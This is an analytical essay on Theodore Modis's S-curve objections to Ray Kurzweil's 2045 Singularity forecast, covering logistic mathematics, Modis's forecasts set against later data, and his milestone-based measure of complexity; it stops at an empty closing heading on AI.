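# Theodore Modis's S-curve critique of Kurzweil's Singularity

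## Kurzweil's claim, Modis's objection and the two curves

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period, some decades ahead, in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. The best-known version of the idea comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he dates the event to 2045. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, has argued against him ever since. Modis objects that natural growth looks exponential only at first, then slows and levels off, forming an S-curve. He thinks the steep curves in Kurzweil's book are the early parts of such S-curves. He applies the same reasoning to the whole history of complexity. In 2002 he placed the peak of its growth around 1990, and he now places it close to the arrival of AI.

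### What Kurzweil claimed

In a reply to Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Kurzweil restated his central thesis, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially and continue to do so as one technology replaces another. Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every equal period, with no ceiling. One measure of price-performance is how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation.

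Kurzweil claims that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years and by a billion in thirty. He also claims that the rate at which engineers replace their fundamental approaches doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He adds that a technology attracts more investment as it becomes cheaper, which raises the growth rate itself. Progress accelerates, in his account, because each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next. When the pace becomes too fast for human engineers, he expects machine intelligence to take over the work and redesign itself in ever shorter cycles.

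Kurzweil gets the date of 2045 from a calculation about hardware, which the research group AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and expects a thousand dollars to buy that much by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars spent on computation in a year would then buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

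Kurzweil projects that a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which requires about thirty doublings in about thirteen years. Annual doubling would supply only thirteen, so the date depends on the growth rate itself rising, not just on continued exponential growth. AI Impacts also finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, since by the same figures a single year's hardware would already match all of humanity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil answers that the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough, which is a judgement about consequences that he cannot derive from a growth curve.

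Kurzweil defines the Singularity, which he expects in 2045, as a time when people greatly enhance their own intellect by merging with the intelligent technology they have made. He kept both the date and the idea of merging in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

The name "Singularity" suggests infinite growth, because in mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond any finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date, but exponential growth is finite at every date. Kurzweil writes in the book that growth rates will stay finite, though extraordinarily large. He repeated the point in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), after the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the concept, and explained that his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can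 hardly see. Kurzweil's claim therefore doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite. To refute it, growth would have to slow down before it reached the levels he needs, as Modis says it will.

### Modis and his texts

Modis studied at Columbia University and did research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He later worked at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and founded Growth Dynamics, a forecasting consultancy. His method comes from work that began with J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, who in 1971 used an S-curve to describe how a new technology replaces an old one. The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti extended such studies to energy sources, railways and cars. Modis took from this tradition the belief that the S-curve is a law of nature for anything that grows in competition. He sees an exponential as only a piece of that curve, so he thinks a forecaster who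 extends the exponential has no law to rely on.

Six of his texts matter here:

- *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) distils 28 turning points, from the big bang to the Internet, out of thirteen lists, and concludes that complexity grew fastest around 1990.
- *The Singularity Myth* (2006) is his review of Kurzweil's book, one of five that the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* requested from members of its editorial board.
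- *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) is a book chapter that enlarges the review, printed with replies by Kurzweil and by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.
- *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022, preprint 2024) proposes that complexity is the rate at which entropy, or disorder, increases, and restates the forecast of a decline.
- *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the analysis with 14 turning points of human history, the latest of them AI.
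- *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) puts AI at the end of the curve's maximum and asks how societies might cope with the descent.

### The two curves

Take a quantity X that grows with time t, such as the number of rabbits in a fenced field, an example Modis uses. If every rabbit breeds at the same rate however many there are, the growth of the population is proportional to its size:

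dX/dt = aX

The left side is the growth per unit of time, and the constant a is the growth rate. The solution is the exponential

X = X₀e^(at)

where X₀ is the number at the start and e is about 2.718. The time it takes to double is 0.693/a. With a equal to 0.1 per year the rabbits double every 6.9 years, and they take just as long to go from ten million to twenty million as from ten to twenty.

The grass in the field can feed only so many. Call that number M, the ceiling. The logistic equation multiplies the exponential one by the fraction of the ceiling that remains:

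dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

While the rabbits are few, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. Modis describes the law as one in which the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth still to come.

A small trick solves the equation. Let R be the ratio of what the population has reached to what remains, X/(M − X). Differentiating R gives dR/dt = aR, so this ratio grows exponentially for ever, even though X does not. Writing t₀ for the time when R equals 1 and rearranging for X gives the logistic curve:

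X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

The trick is also why Modis can draw the rise of coal or oil as a straight line in his charts of energy use. His vertical axis shows R on a logarithmic scale, and the resulting line needs only two constants to describe a century of an energy source's history.

Three more terms describe a position on the curve. Penetration is X/M, the share of the ceiling reached so far. The inflection point is the midpoint, at time t₀ and 50% penetration, where growth per year is greatest and equals aM/4. The logistic life cycle is that growth per year plotted over time: a symmetric bell that rises to the inflection point and falls away after it. In his work on complexity Modis fits this bell, the first derivative of the S-curve:

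dX/dt = Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))(1 + e^(a(t − t₀)))]

The percentage growth rate equals a(1 − X/M), so it declines from the start, long before the yearly additions begin to shrink.

In a 2012 illustration, Modis used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.1 per year and a midpoint in year 50. The exponential that matches this logistic early on is 100e^(0.1(t − 50)). In year 0, the logistic is 0.669 and the exponential is 0.674.

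| Penetration of the logistic | Year | Logistic | Exponential | Logistic growth per year | Exponential growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 28 | 10 | 11.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 90% | 72 | 90 | 900 | 0.90 | 90 |

For the first 28 years both quantities grow about fifteenfold and stay within 11% of each other. After another 22 years the exponential is twice the logistic, and 22 years after that it is ten times as large. The ratio of the exponential to the logistic is 1/(1 − penetration) for any values of a and M. Modis tabulates the same gap, 11.1% at 10% penetration and 100% at 50%. These percentages are relative to the current level of the S-curve, though he describes them as fractions of the ceiling. He then uses the gap to estimate how much growth a trend has left.

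The last columns show that yearly additions can rise while percentage growth falls. Between year 28 and year 50, the logistic's growth per year nearly triples, from 0.90 to 2.50, while its percentage growth drops from 9% a year to 5%. An observer who watched only the yearly additions would see clear acceleration.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and that explosive growth follows shortly after. A chart in his book, with a vertical axis that runs from 0 to 160, marks the knee.

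An exponential has no such spot. Taking logarithms of its formula gives ln X = ln X₀ + at, which is a straight line with slope a. The curve therefore rises evenly throughout on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. The bend appears only on a linear scale, and its position depends on how high the vertical axis goes. Modis drew the same exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

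Suppose a reader of the worked example sees the knee where the exponential reaches a tenth of the chart's height. If the axis stops at 100, the knee appears when X is 10, in year 27. If the axis stops at 1,000, it appears in year 50, and if the axis stops at 10, in year 4. Every tenfold change of scale moves the knee by 23 years, because multiplying an exponential by ten gives the same curve shifted in time. People who scale their charts to fit the latest data will therefore see a knee in the recent past, whenever they draw them.

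Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that an exponential mathematically "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its consequences do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the effect on the world was profound.

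This is a fair defence of the idea that some levels matter more than others, but it changes the meaning of "knee" to a threshold in society. To locate that threshold, one has to know how many nodes, or how much computing power, it takes to change people's lives, and that number can't be read off the curve. Modis similarly calls the knee an absolute level that most observers would regard as high, and he sees this as an obvious source of bias. By contrast, a logistic curve has landmarks, its midpoint and its ceiling, so we can work out how far along it we are if the growth really is logistic and someone can estimate the ceiling.

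On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve starts out as the same straight line as an exponential and then levels off. Modis therefore called a straight line on such a plot the hallmark of exponential growth, "or alternatively, the early part of logistic growth". The same data points can fit both Kurzweil's trends and Modis's curves. For example, *The Singularity Is Near* reproduces Modis's list of 28 turning points as evidence of smooth acceleration, while Modis concluded from them that the acceleration was about to end.

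In the equations, Kurzweil and Modis disagree only about the value of M, the ceiling on growth. If M is infinite, the bracket in the logistic equation equals 1, leaving exponential growth. Kurzweil does not claim that M is infinite. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and that physics sets a final limit to computation, but he puts that limit at least a trillionfold away and expects new technologies to sustain growth until then. Modis replies that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, with a ceiling much closer to the present.

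## The argument that every exponential is an early S-curve

Kurzweil accepts that growth will stop eventually, so Modis has to show that the ceiling is near. He argues that all natural growth is logistic and that a trend already disrupting society has reached at least several percent of its ceiling. If both are true, whatever looks explosive today can grow only by a limited factor, which Modis put at under 100 in 2006 and at no more than 14 in 2012.

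### Logistic growth as a law of nature

In 2006, Modis allowed no exceptions to the first premise. He wrote that even an explosion has a beginning, a maturity and an end, so its running total follows a steep S-curve. He also applies the law to Kurzweil's favourite measure, calculations per second per dollar, which divides processor performance by price. He thinks performance and price each follow their own logistic curve, so a forecaster should estimate the two curves before taking their ratio.

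Neither Modis nor Kurzweil denies that anything that uses up a finite resource must stop growing. But the logistic equation also requires a fixed ceiling on growth. Rabbits in a fenced field have one because they can't make more grass. Computing power may not, because engineers can develop a new kind of chip with a higher ceiling than the old kind.

### Three cases and their knees

To support the second premise, Modis examined three cases in 2006 and returned to them in 2012. The cases were cumulative US oil production, world population, and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For each, he picked the moment when growth first looked explosive, which he called the "knee" after Kurzweil, and calculated what share of its ceiling the process had reached by then.

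| Case | Knee and share of the ceiling, 2006 | Knee and share of the ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| US oil | 10% | Early 1930s, 7% |
| World population | 1950, 28%; or mid-seventeenth century, 8% | Mid-nineteenth century, 8% |
| Moore's law | Present day, 3% | Present day, 12.5% |
| Range Modis adopts | 3–28% | 7–13% |
| Growth left after the knee | Under 30-fold, rounded up to under 100-fold | At most 14-fold |

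Oil is Modis's best case. The total followed an S-curve closely, and he places the knee in the early 1930s because cars had by then replaced almost all horses in personal transport. For population, his candidates for the knee are three centuries apart. In 2012 he also mistakenly dated the start of the population explosion to the middle of the nineteenth century, when the world had 1.2 billion people, or 13% of his ceiling of 9 billion. The 8% figure corresponds to the 700 million people of the mid-seventeenth century, the date he had used in 2006.

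Modis could not observe a ceiling for Moore's law, so he took one from Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who formulated the law. Moore expected five more generations of chips in the earlier article and three in the later one. Five doublings multiply the transistor count by 32 and three multiply it by 8, which gives the 3% and the 12.5%. Modis put the knee at the present day because Kurzweil had. The Moore's law case therefore assumes the nearby ceiling that it is supposed to help prove.

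Moore's law provides a counterexample. Personal computers were already changing office work by 1990, when Microsoft released Windows 3.0. If transistor counts doubled every two years, as Modis says, they grew about 2,000-fold between 1990 and 2012, and he allowed up to eightfold growth after that. A knee in 1990 would then be at about 0.006% of his ceiling, hundreds of times lower than the 3% at the bottom of his range.

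### A minimum for the ceiling, and no maximum

In 2012 Modis added a mathematical argument, based on the widening gap between a logistic curve and its matching exponential. Since the exponential is 1/(1 − p) times the logistic at penetration p, the gap relative to the logistic's current level is:

gap = p/(1 − p)

| Penetration p | Gap between the curves | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
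|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 14.3 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33.3% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

The gap between an exponential and an S-curve reaches 15% when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling, and Modis judges that nobody could overlook a gap that large. He concludes that a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13% of its ceiling, with at least sevenfold growth remaining.

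If observers can rule out any gap larger than d, the formula implies that the ceiling is at least 1 + 1/d times the current level. That is 7.7 times if d is 15%, and 101 times if d is 1%. So the more closely a trend follows its exponential, the more growth must lie ahead, which supports Kurzweil's case. The formula gives no maximum, because a process at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential. In practice the minimum is lower than the table suggests, since a forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data and will notice the bend late. For example, an exponential fitted US oil production well until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of its ceiling.

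To set a maximum for the remaining growth factor, Modis uses an analogy with infant mortality. A tree seedling shorter than 10% of its final height may be eaten by a rabbit or trampled. He infers that a process below 10% of its final size can't have a serious impact on society. *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short version of the argument, combines this lower limit with the 13% to get a remaining factor between 7 and 10.

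But the seedling's height indicates how likely it is to survive, whereas Modis needs a measure of how much it affects its surroundings. Two of his own cases, oil at 7% and population at 8%, already fall below the limit. He also remarks that a few centimetres might seem unimaginably large to a cell in the seedling's root, and dismisses this as a distorted point of view. That point of view is relevant, though, because whether a technology disrupts people's lives depends on its size compared with them, and they may be very small compared with its ceiling.

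The same weakness affects the argument about computing. In 2006 Modis read from one of Kurzweil's charts that supercomputers would reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045 if the trend lasted. He treated that year as the knee of the curve, allowed less than a hundredfold growth after it, and concluded that the ceiling is below 10²⁵. Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond. Modis's assumptions actually put the ceiling below 6 × 10²⁵, but this error is tiny compared with the factor of 10²⁵ between the two forecasts.

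The year chosen for the knee matters more. Kurzweil placed the knee around 2005, and Modis accepted that date for Moore's law. If Modis had also accepted it for supercomputers, their ceiling would be less than a hundred times the 2005 level, which annual doubling would reach by 2012. He instead placed the knee forty years later, which raised the ceiling enormously without any new evidence about computers.

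In 2012 Modis gave a different reason for a low ceiling, arguing that people will stop wanting more computing power, just as they no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Demand can limit a technology, but to find that limit he would have to study what people could do with more computation, and he doesn't attempt this.

### Successive technologies and the envelope curve

In the reply printed after Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis had used ideas from his book against a thesis he never held. He pointed to five sections of the book that discuss S-curves. Each method of computing, he said, grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and engineers replace it. They shrank vacuum tubes during the 1950s until that approach ran out, then moved on to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He counted at least four such replacements and expected three-dimensional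 chips to be the next. Calculations per second per constant dollar had kept growing through these changes for well over a century, and he saw the growth speeding up.

Kurzweil also rejected most of Modis's examples. Modis had argued that society keeps dangerous trends in check without anyone planning it. American car deaths, for instance, stayed at around 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years from the mid-1920s, even as the number of cars grew. Kurzweil answered that car deaths, AIDS, GDP, population and nuclear power are not information technologies, and that the number of Internet users obviously has to saturate. He is right that car deaths are a poor guide to computing, because people want fewer deaths but more computing for their money.

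Kurzweil still has to explain why information technology should be an exception to such a common pattern. He argues that S-curves are typical of biological growth, in which a species of fixed complexity competes for finite local resources, whereas technology keeps producing designs that do more with the same resources.

Modis had anticipated the argument that a new S-curve begins where the last one ended. He agrees, but says the whole sequence can trace a larger S-curve, the envelope curve, which also saturates. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In the envelope that Modis constructed, the component curves last longest near the midpoint and get shorter towards both ends. At 87% of the envelope's ceiling, a component lasts 30% as long as the longest one. Modis writes that a labourer on a computer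 maker's loading dock who notices product names changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted.

Kurzweil claims that engineers replace their fundamental approaches ever more often, and takes this as a sign of acceleration. Modis draws the opposite conclusion, since in his table ever shorter life cycles mean that the envelope has passed its midpoint. He applied the method to Microsoft's operating systems and placed the midpoint at Windows XP and the end of growth in the late 2020s, so later versions should have had shorter and shorter lives. But Windows 10 went without a successor from 2015 to 2021, longer than Windows XP had.

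Kurzweil was too quick to dismiss the envelope as irrelevant, because a sequence of S-curves can level off. But Modis doesn't show where the envelope for computing would level off. There are only so many stable elements, and a country needs only so many railways, but nobody has a comparable count for methods of computation.

Modis's own estimates of the ceiling on world population depend heavily on the period he uses. Data from 1900 to 2009 give him a ceiling of 9 billion people. Data from the years 0 to 2000 give him 1.75 trillion, reached around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. (He also says that this second curve has reached 23% of its ceiling, which can't be right if the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, since 6 billion is only 0.3% of that.) He takes the larger figure half seriously, because Marchetti had calculated that the Earth could support about a trillion people, and Modis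 thinks further S-curves could follow the present one. If an envelope can be almost 200 times as high as the current step, knowing that it exists is little help in predicting when growth will end.

Kurzweil also has more to prove. Four successful replacements of one computing technology by another don't guarantee that a fifth will arrive on time, and Modis expects a period of slow growth between any two S-curves. A long lull in the growth of calculations per dollar would count against Kurzweil. His argument also depends on physics allowing further improvement by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold improvement takes about forty doublings, so at one doubling a year from 2012, growth would reach that limit around 2052, or sooner if the growth rate itself rises, as he expects. His date of 2045 for the Singularity falls within that limit, but only narrowly.

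### How much computing would be enough

Vernor Vinge, whose reply also appears with Modis's chapter, enjoyed the cosmic reach of the analysis but focused on a different question. He regarded the Singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, and asked how much computing power and what software this would take, and whether progress would get that far. He saw good progress along almost all the research paths that might lead there.

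Growth that levels off can still pass Vinge's threshold first. To rule this out, Modis would have to show that the ceiling lies below the threshold, but by his own figures it seems to lie above it, at least for hardware. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, or about 10¹⁶ per brain. A supercomputer at Modis's ceiling of 10²⁵ would match a billion brains in calculations per second.

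Software could still hold back progress even if hardware improves, but it can also advance independently. Kurzweil cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Computers could therefore keep becoming more capable even if transistors reach a limit.

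Modis also has an objection to superhuman machines that doesn't involve growth curves. Humans have what he calls physical intelligence, meaning that their bodies grow, heal and fight disease in ways that science barely understands. To acquire this knowledge, he says, machines would need bodies they could build and maintain, which would already require the knowledge. This is an obstacle only if the knowledge has to come all at once. Human researchers have learned about the body piece by piece, improving their tools along the way, and Modis doesn't explain why machines couldn't do the same.

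### What happened to the forecasts

Modis made several forecasts with numbers and dates, which test how well he can predict a ceiling. His most successful forecast was about AIDS in the United States. Using data up to 1988, when others feared for the survival of the species, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, with its growth almost complete by 1994. Figures from the Centers for Disease Control, which Modis plots up to 1998, show that growth had essentially ended by 1995.

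Modis attributes the levelling-off of AIDS deaths to society's subconscious concern, but a fitted curve can't identify a cause. More effective drugs then reduced deaths after 1995, so nobody can tell how long they would have stayed near 2.3% of all US deaths without treatment.

Modis's Internet forecasts failed badly. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom years over and expected no significant growth outside the United States and Europe for a couple of decades. In 2012 he wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67%. He expected the rest of the world, then at 18%, to reach a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

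The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States* (2026) puts the share of the US population online at 94.7% in 2024. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) gives 94% for people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union in 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union, roughly 0.8 billion people, were online, about 73% of the rest of the world would be too. Only the low-income countries, at 32%, are close to the level Modis expected for the rest of the world as a whole.

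The yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) suggest how such a mistake can arise. The share of American adults online was 74% in 2007 and still only 76% in 2010, which could easily pass for a ceiling. It then rose to 83% by 2012 and 97% by 2026. Internet use did level off, as Modis's theory requires, but close to 100%. He had allowed for a new S-curve in poorer countries after about a decade of slow growth. That allowance makes the theory compatible with almost any outcome, but if a new curve can raise the ceiling, the theory sets no firm limit on growth.

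For transistors, Modis expected less than eightfold growth from about 2012, and drew a curve that levels off by the late 2020s. The newest chip on his chart, Intel's Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. The comparison isn't exact, because the M1 Max combines central and graphics processors on one chip, but its count is more than twice his limit and 18 times Poulson's. That is not far short of the 23-fold growth that doubling every two years would give over nine years. Moore and Kurzweil also expected this growth to end earlier, Moore around 2015 and Kurzweil before 2020.

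Modis may yet be right about world population. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) counted 8.2 billion people in 2024 and projected a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, well above his 9 billion. Buchholz (2026) reports in *Global population growth is slowing* that, on the same projections, the total will pass 10 billion in 2061.

A newer and more contested forecast agrees with Modis. In August 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projected that the population could peak at 9 billion as early as 2056, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026). They estimate that women now have an average of about 2.2 children or fewer, and they find no clear sign that the long decline in births is ending in any country. But both projections have the population shrinking after its peak, and a logistic curve never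 comes down. If that happens, Modis will need a second, downward curve, as he did for AIDS deaths after 1995.

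## Measuring complexity by the spacing of milestones

Forecasts about complexity are harder to check than forecasts about population, transistors or Internet users, because complexity has no agreed unit. In his 2002 paper, Modis called the term vague and unscientific, and proposed to measure complexity indirectly, by the gaps between major historical milestones. He reasoned that if milestones come closer and closer together, each must add more complexity than the one before, and a curve fitted to the gaps should show when they will stop shrinking.

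### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis gathered thirteen lists of major events. One was Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Another came, without dates, from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and the thirteenth was Modis's own. Together the lists contain 302 dates. He sorted them into time buckets that get longer further back in time, each chosen to contain one cluster of dates. The clusters became his 28 canonical milestones. The first is the big bang, and the last is the Internet together with the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995.

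To get from dates to complexity, he defined the importance of a milestone:

importance = complexity added × time to the next milestone

A milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world then stays as it is for longer. Since he kept only milestones of the highest rank, he treated them all as equally important. If I is that common importance and ΔTᵢ is the gap between milestone i and the next one, the complexity that milestone i adds is:

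ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

The figures in Modis's tables correspond to I = 1, with gaps in years. He dates modern physics to 1900 and the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to 1950, so modern physics added 1/50, or 0.020, to complexity. The 1950 cluster preceded the Internet by 45 years and added 0.022. The Internet's contribution can't be calculated until the next milestone arrives.

This formula uses only the dates of the milestones. Kurzweil objected that some milestones, such as mass extinctions, reduce complexity. Modis answered that extinctions make room for new species, which leave the world more complex by the next milestone. That may be true, but the method can't test it, because it assumes that every event on the list adds complexity, and that an event adds more the sooner the next one follows.

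### Two fits and one decisive gap

Modis judged that no exponential or logistic function of time could describe milestones that span billions of years and crowd towards the present, so he plotted complexity against each milestone's sequence number instead of its date. He then fitted two curves, an exponential and a logistic life cycle (the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve), and compared them by their chi-square. To calculate chi-square, the differences between the curve and the data points are each divided by the point's error bar, then squared and added up. A satisfactory fit has a chi-square close to its degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants.

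The exponential fit had a chi-square of 28.3 with 25 degrees of freedom, and the logistic fit had 20.2 with 24. Both are acceptable, but Modis preferred the logistic because its confidence level was 70%, compared with 30% for the exponential. The logistic fit's peak falls at milestone 27.89. Milestone 27 is in 1950 and milestone 28 is in 1995, so the peak is at 1950 + 0.89 × 45, or about 1990.

The published constants also show what gap each curve implies:

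| From | To | Gap on Modis's list (years) | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial revolution | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution | Modern physics | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | Internet | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet | Next milestone | Unknown in 2002 | 13.4 | 38 |

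The exponential is closer on the first three gaps, though only marginally on the third, and the logistic is closer on the fourth. Modis said in 2022 that the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point. The evidence that growth has begun to slow therefore rests mainly on one gap of 45 years.

That gap is also among the least certain. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and its calendar format is too coarse to separate recent events. Modis added his own list partly for this reason, and it supplies both the 1950 and the 1995 date. Where a cluster had only one entry, as happened in the last hundred years, he could not calculate an error from the spread of dates, so he arbitrarily assigned the average error.

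Small changes would remove the bend. The last gap would match the exponential if it were 29 years instead of 45. That is a change of 16 years, and the events in the 1950 cluster alone span 18 years, from the start of World War II in 1939 to Sputnik in 1957. If the 1950 cluster were 1.6 times as important as the average milestone, its complexity would lie on the exponential without any change of date. If all the error bars were twice as wide, the difference in chi-square would shrink from 8.1 to 2, which could easily arise by chance.

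In 2006, Modis wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". In 2012, he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" for the logistic, and relied more on the forecasts.

### Earlier pauses

The gaps between milestones have nearly stopped shrinking before. On the canonical list, 997 years separate classical Greece from the cluster of zero, decimals and the fall of Rome, and 901 years separate that cluster from the Renaissance. The next gap was 316 years, so a forecaster in 1500 who concluded from the previous two that acceleration was ending would have been wrong.

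Modis noticed such pauses and drew seven smaller S-curves through his data, from a "cosmic" one to a "scientific" one. In each, milestones first crowd together and then settle into roughly even spacing. The scientific curve was 90% complete by 1900, so the even spacing of the twentieth century could be its plateau. After each of the six earlier plateaus, the milestones began to crowd together again. Modis expects the next step to go down instead because he thinks the large curve has passed its peak, but the main evidence for that peak is also the even spacing of the twentieth century.

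*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, by David LePoire, also combines small and large S-curves, with all the complexity that can be discovered as the ceiling. If such curves are nested, a forecaster who sees a flat stretch must determine whether it belongs to a small curve or the large one. Modis's data, with one or two flat gaps at the end, are too few to distinguish between them.

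### An exponential that reaches infinity

The two fits give very different dates for the next milestone. Counting from 1995, the exponential puts it in 2008 and the logistic in 2033. (In 2002, Modis counted from 2000 and so printed 2038 for the logistic.)

In the exponential fit, each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of e^0.7554, or 2.13. The gaps after the Internet are 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7 and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

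13.4 / (1 − 1/2.13) ≈ 25 years

The series would therefore end around 2020. Modis, again counting from 2000, wrote that people still alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that can ever take place. He took this absurd result as a common-sense reason to prefer the logistic.

The absurdity comes from using milestone numbers in place of time. The frequency of milestones, which is one divided by the gap between them, grows exponentially with milestone number but hyperbolically with calendar time. If T years remain until the series ends, the next gap takes up a fraction 1 − 1/2.13 of them, so the frequency is about 1.9/T, which becomes infinite when T reaches zero.

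In a 2020 update, Modis pointed out that under the exponential trend, milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had. In 2022, he counted five missing milestones by then and cited their absence as evidence against the position of the Singularity's supporters.

The missing milestones are good evidence against the hyperbola, but they don't refute ordinary exponential growth. Suppose milestones were arriving at a rate of one per 45 years in 1995, and the rate then grew by 1% a year. The next milestone would be due in 2032, almost exactly when Modis's logistic puts it, and the one after that in 2059. The logistic puts that second milestone in 2078, so only the second date clearly distinguishes the two curves. If the 1995 rate instead doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims for technical approaches, the two milestones would be due in about 2015 and 2024.

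Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term historical trends at HSE University in Moscow, made the hyperbola explicit. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, fitted the frequency of Modis's milestones per year directly against calendar time and obtained

frequency = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. The fit is extremely close (R² = 0.999). He found nearly the same curve, with a singular date of 2027, in a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing of Modis's. He also points to a 1960 article in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues described world population by a similar hyperbola. Theirs reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

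Korotayev doesn't expect a literal singularity. World population followed the hyperbola until the early 1970s and then fell below it, and he expects the same of the wider acceleration. He and Modis agree that the growth must slow down, though Korotayev dates the end of the acceleration to the early 1970s, about twenty years before Modis's original peak.

### Whether recent events only look more important

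Kurzweil had used the same milestones, in four charts, as evidence of smooth acceleration. Modis complained that Kurzweil had neither checked the data nor estimated their uncertainty. Some of the data were weak, such as a list that a biology professor had posted as a class assignment. Kurzweil had also claimed fifteen independent sources, although one was an average of thirteen of the others. The criticisms are fair, but the weak data affect Modis's logistic curve just as much.

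Kevin Kelly raised a deeper problem in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. One of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity", stops about thirty years before the present. Extending its line makes the singularity appear to be happening now. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Korotayev partly meets this objection by calculating the singularity date from the data instead of assuming that it is the present. But his result still depends on which events people choose to list.

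Modis raised that difficulty himself in 2012, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. We remember more of the recent past than of the distant past, and he conceded that this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

His canonical list fits this explanation well. Between a hundred and a billion years ago, every tenfold stretch of time contains two to four milestones. Someone who named about three great events from each such stretch would produce a hyperbola even if the world were not accelerating. Modis's buckets contribute to the pattern too, because they lengthen towards the past and each yields one milestone. Modis and Panov worked separately and their lists agree, but both looked back from about the year 2000, so the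 same bias of memory could have shaped both lists.

In 2025, Modis replied that milestones of the highest importance should still be remembered. He added that the shape of the bend depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a major one. This reasonably answers the worry about forgotten events, but it doesn't show that the Internet and the Renaissance are equally important, which his formula requires.

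### AI as the fourteenth milestone

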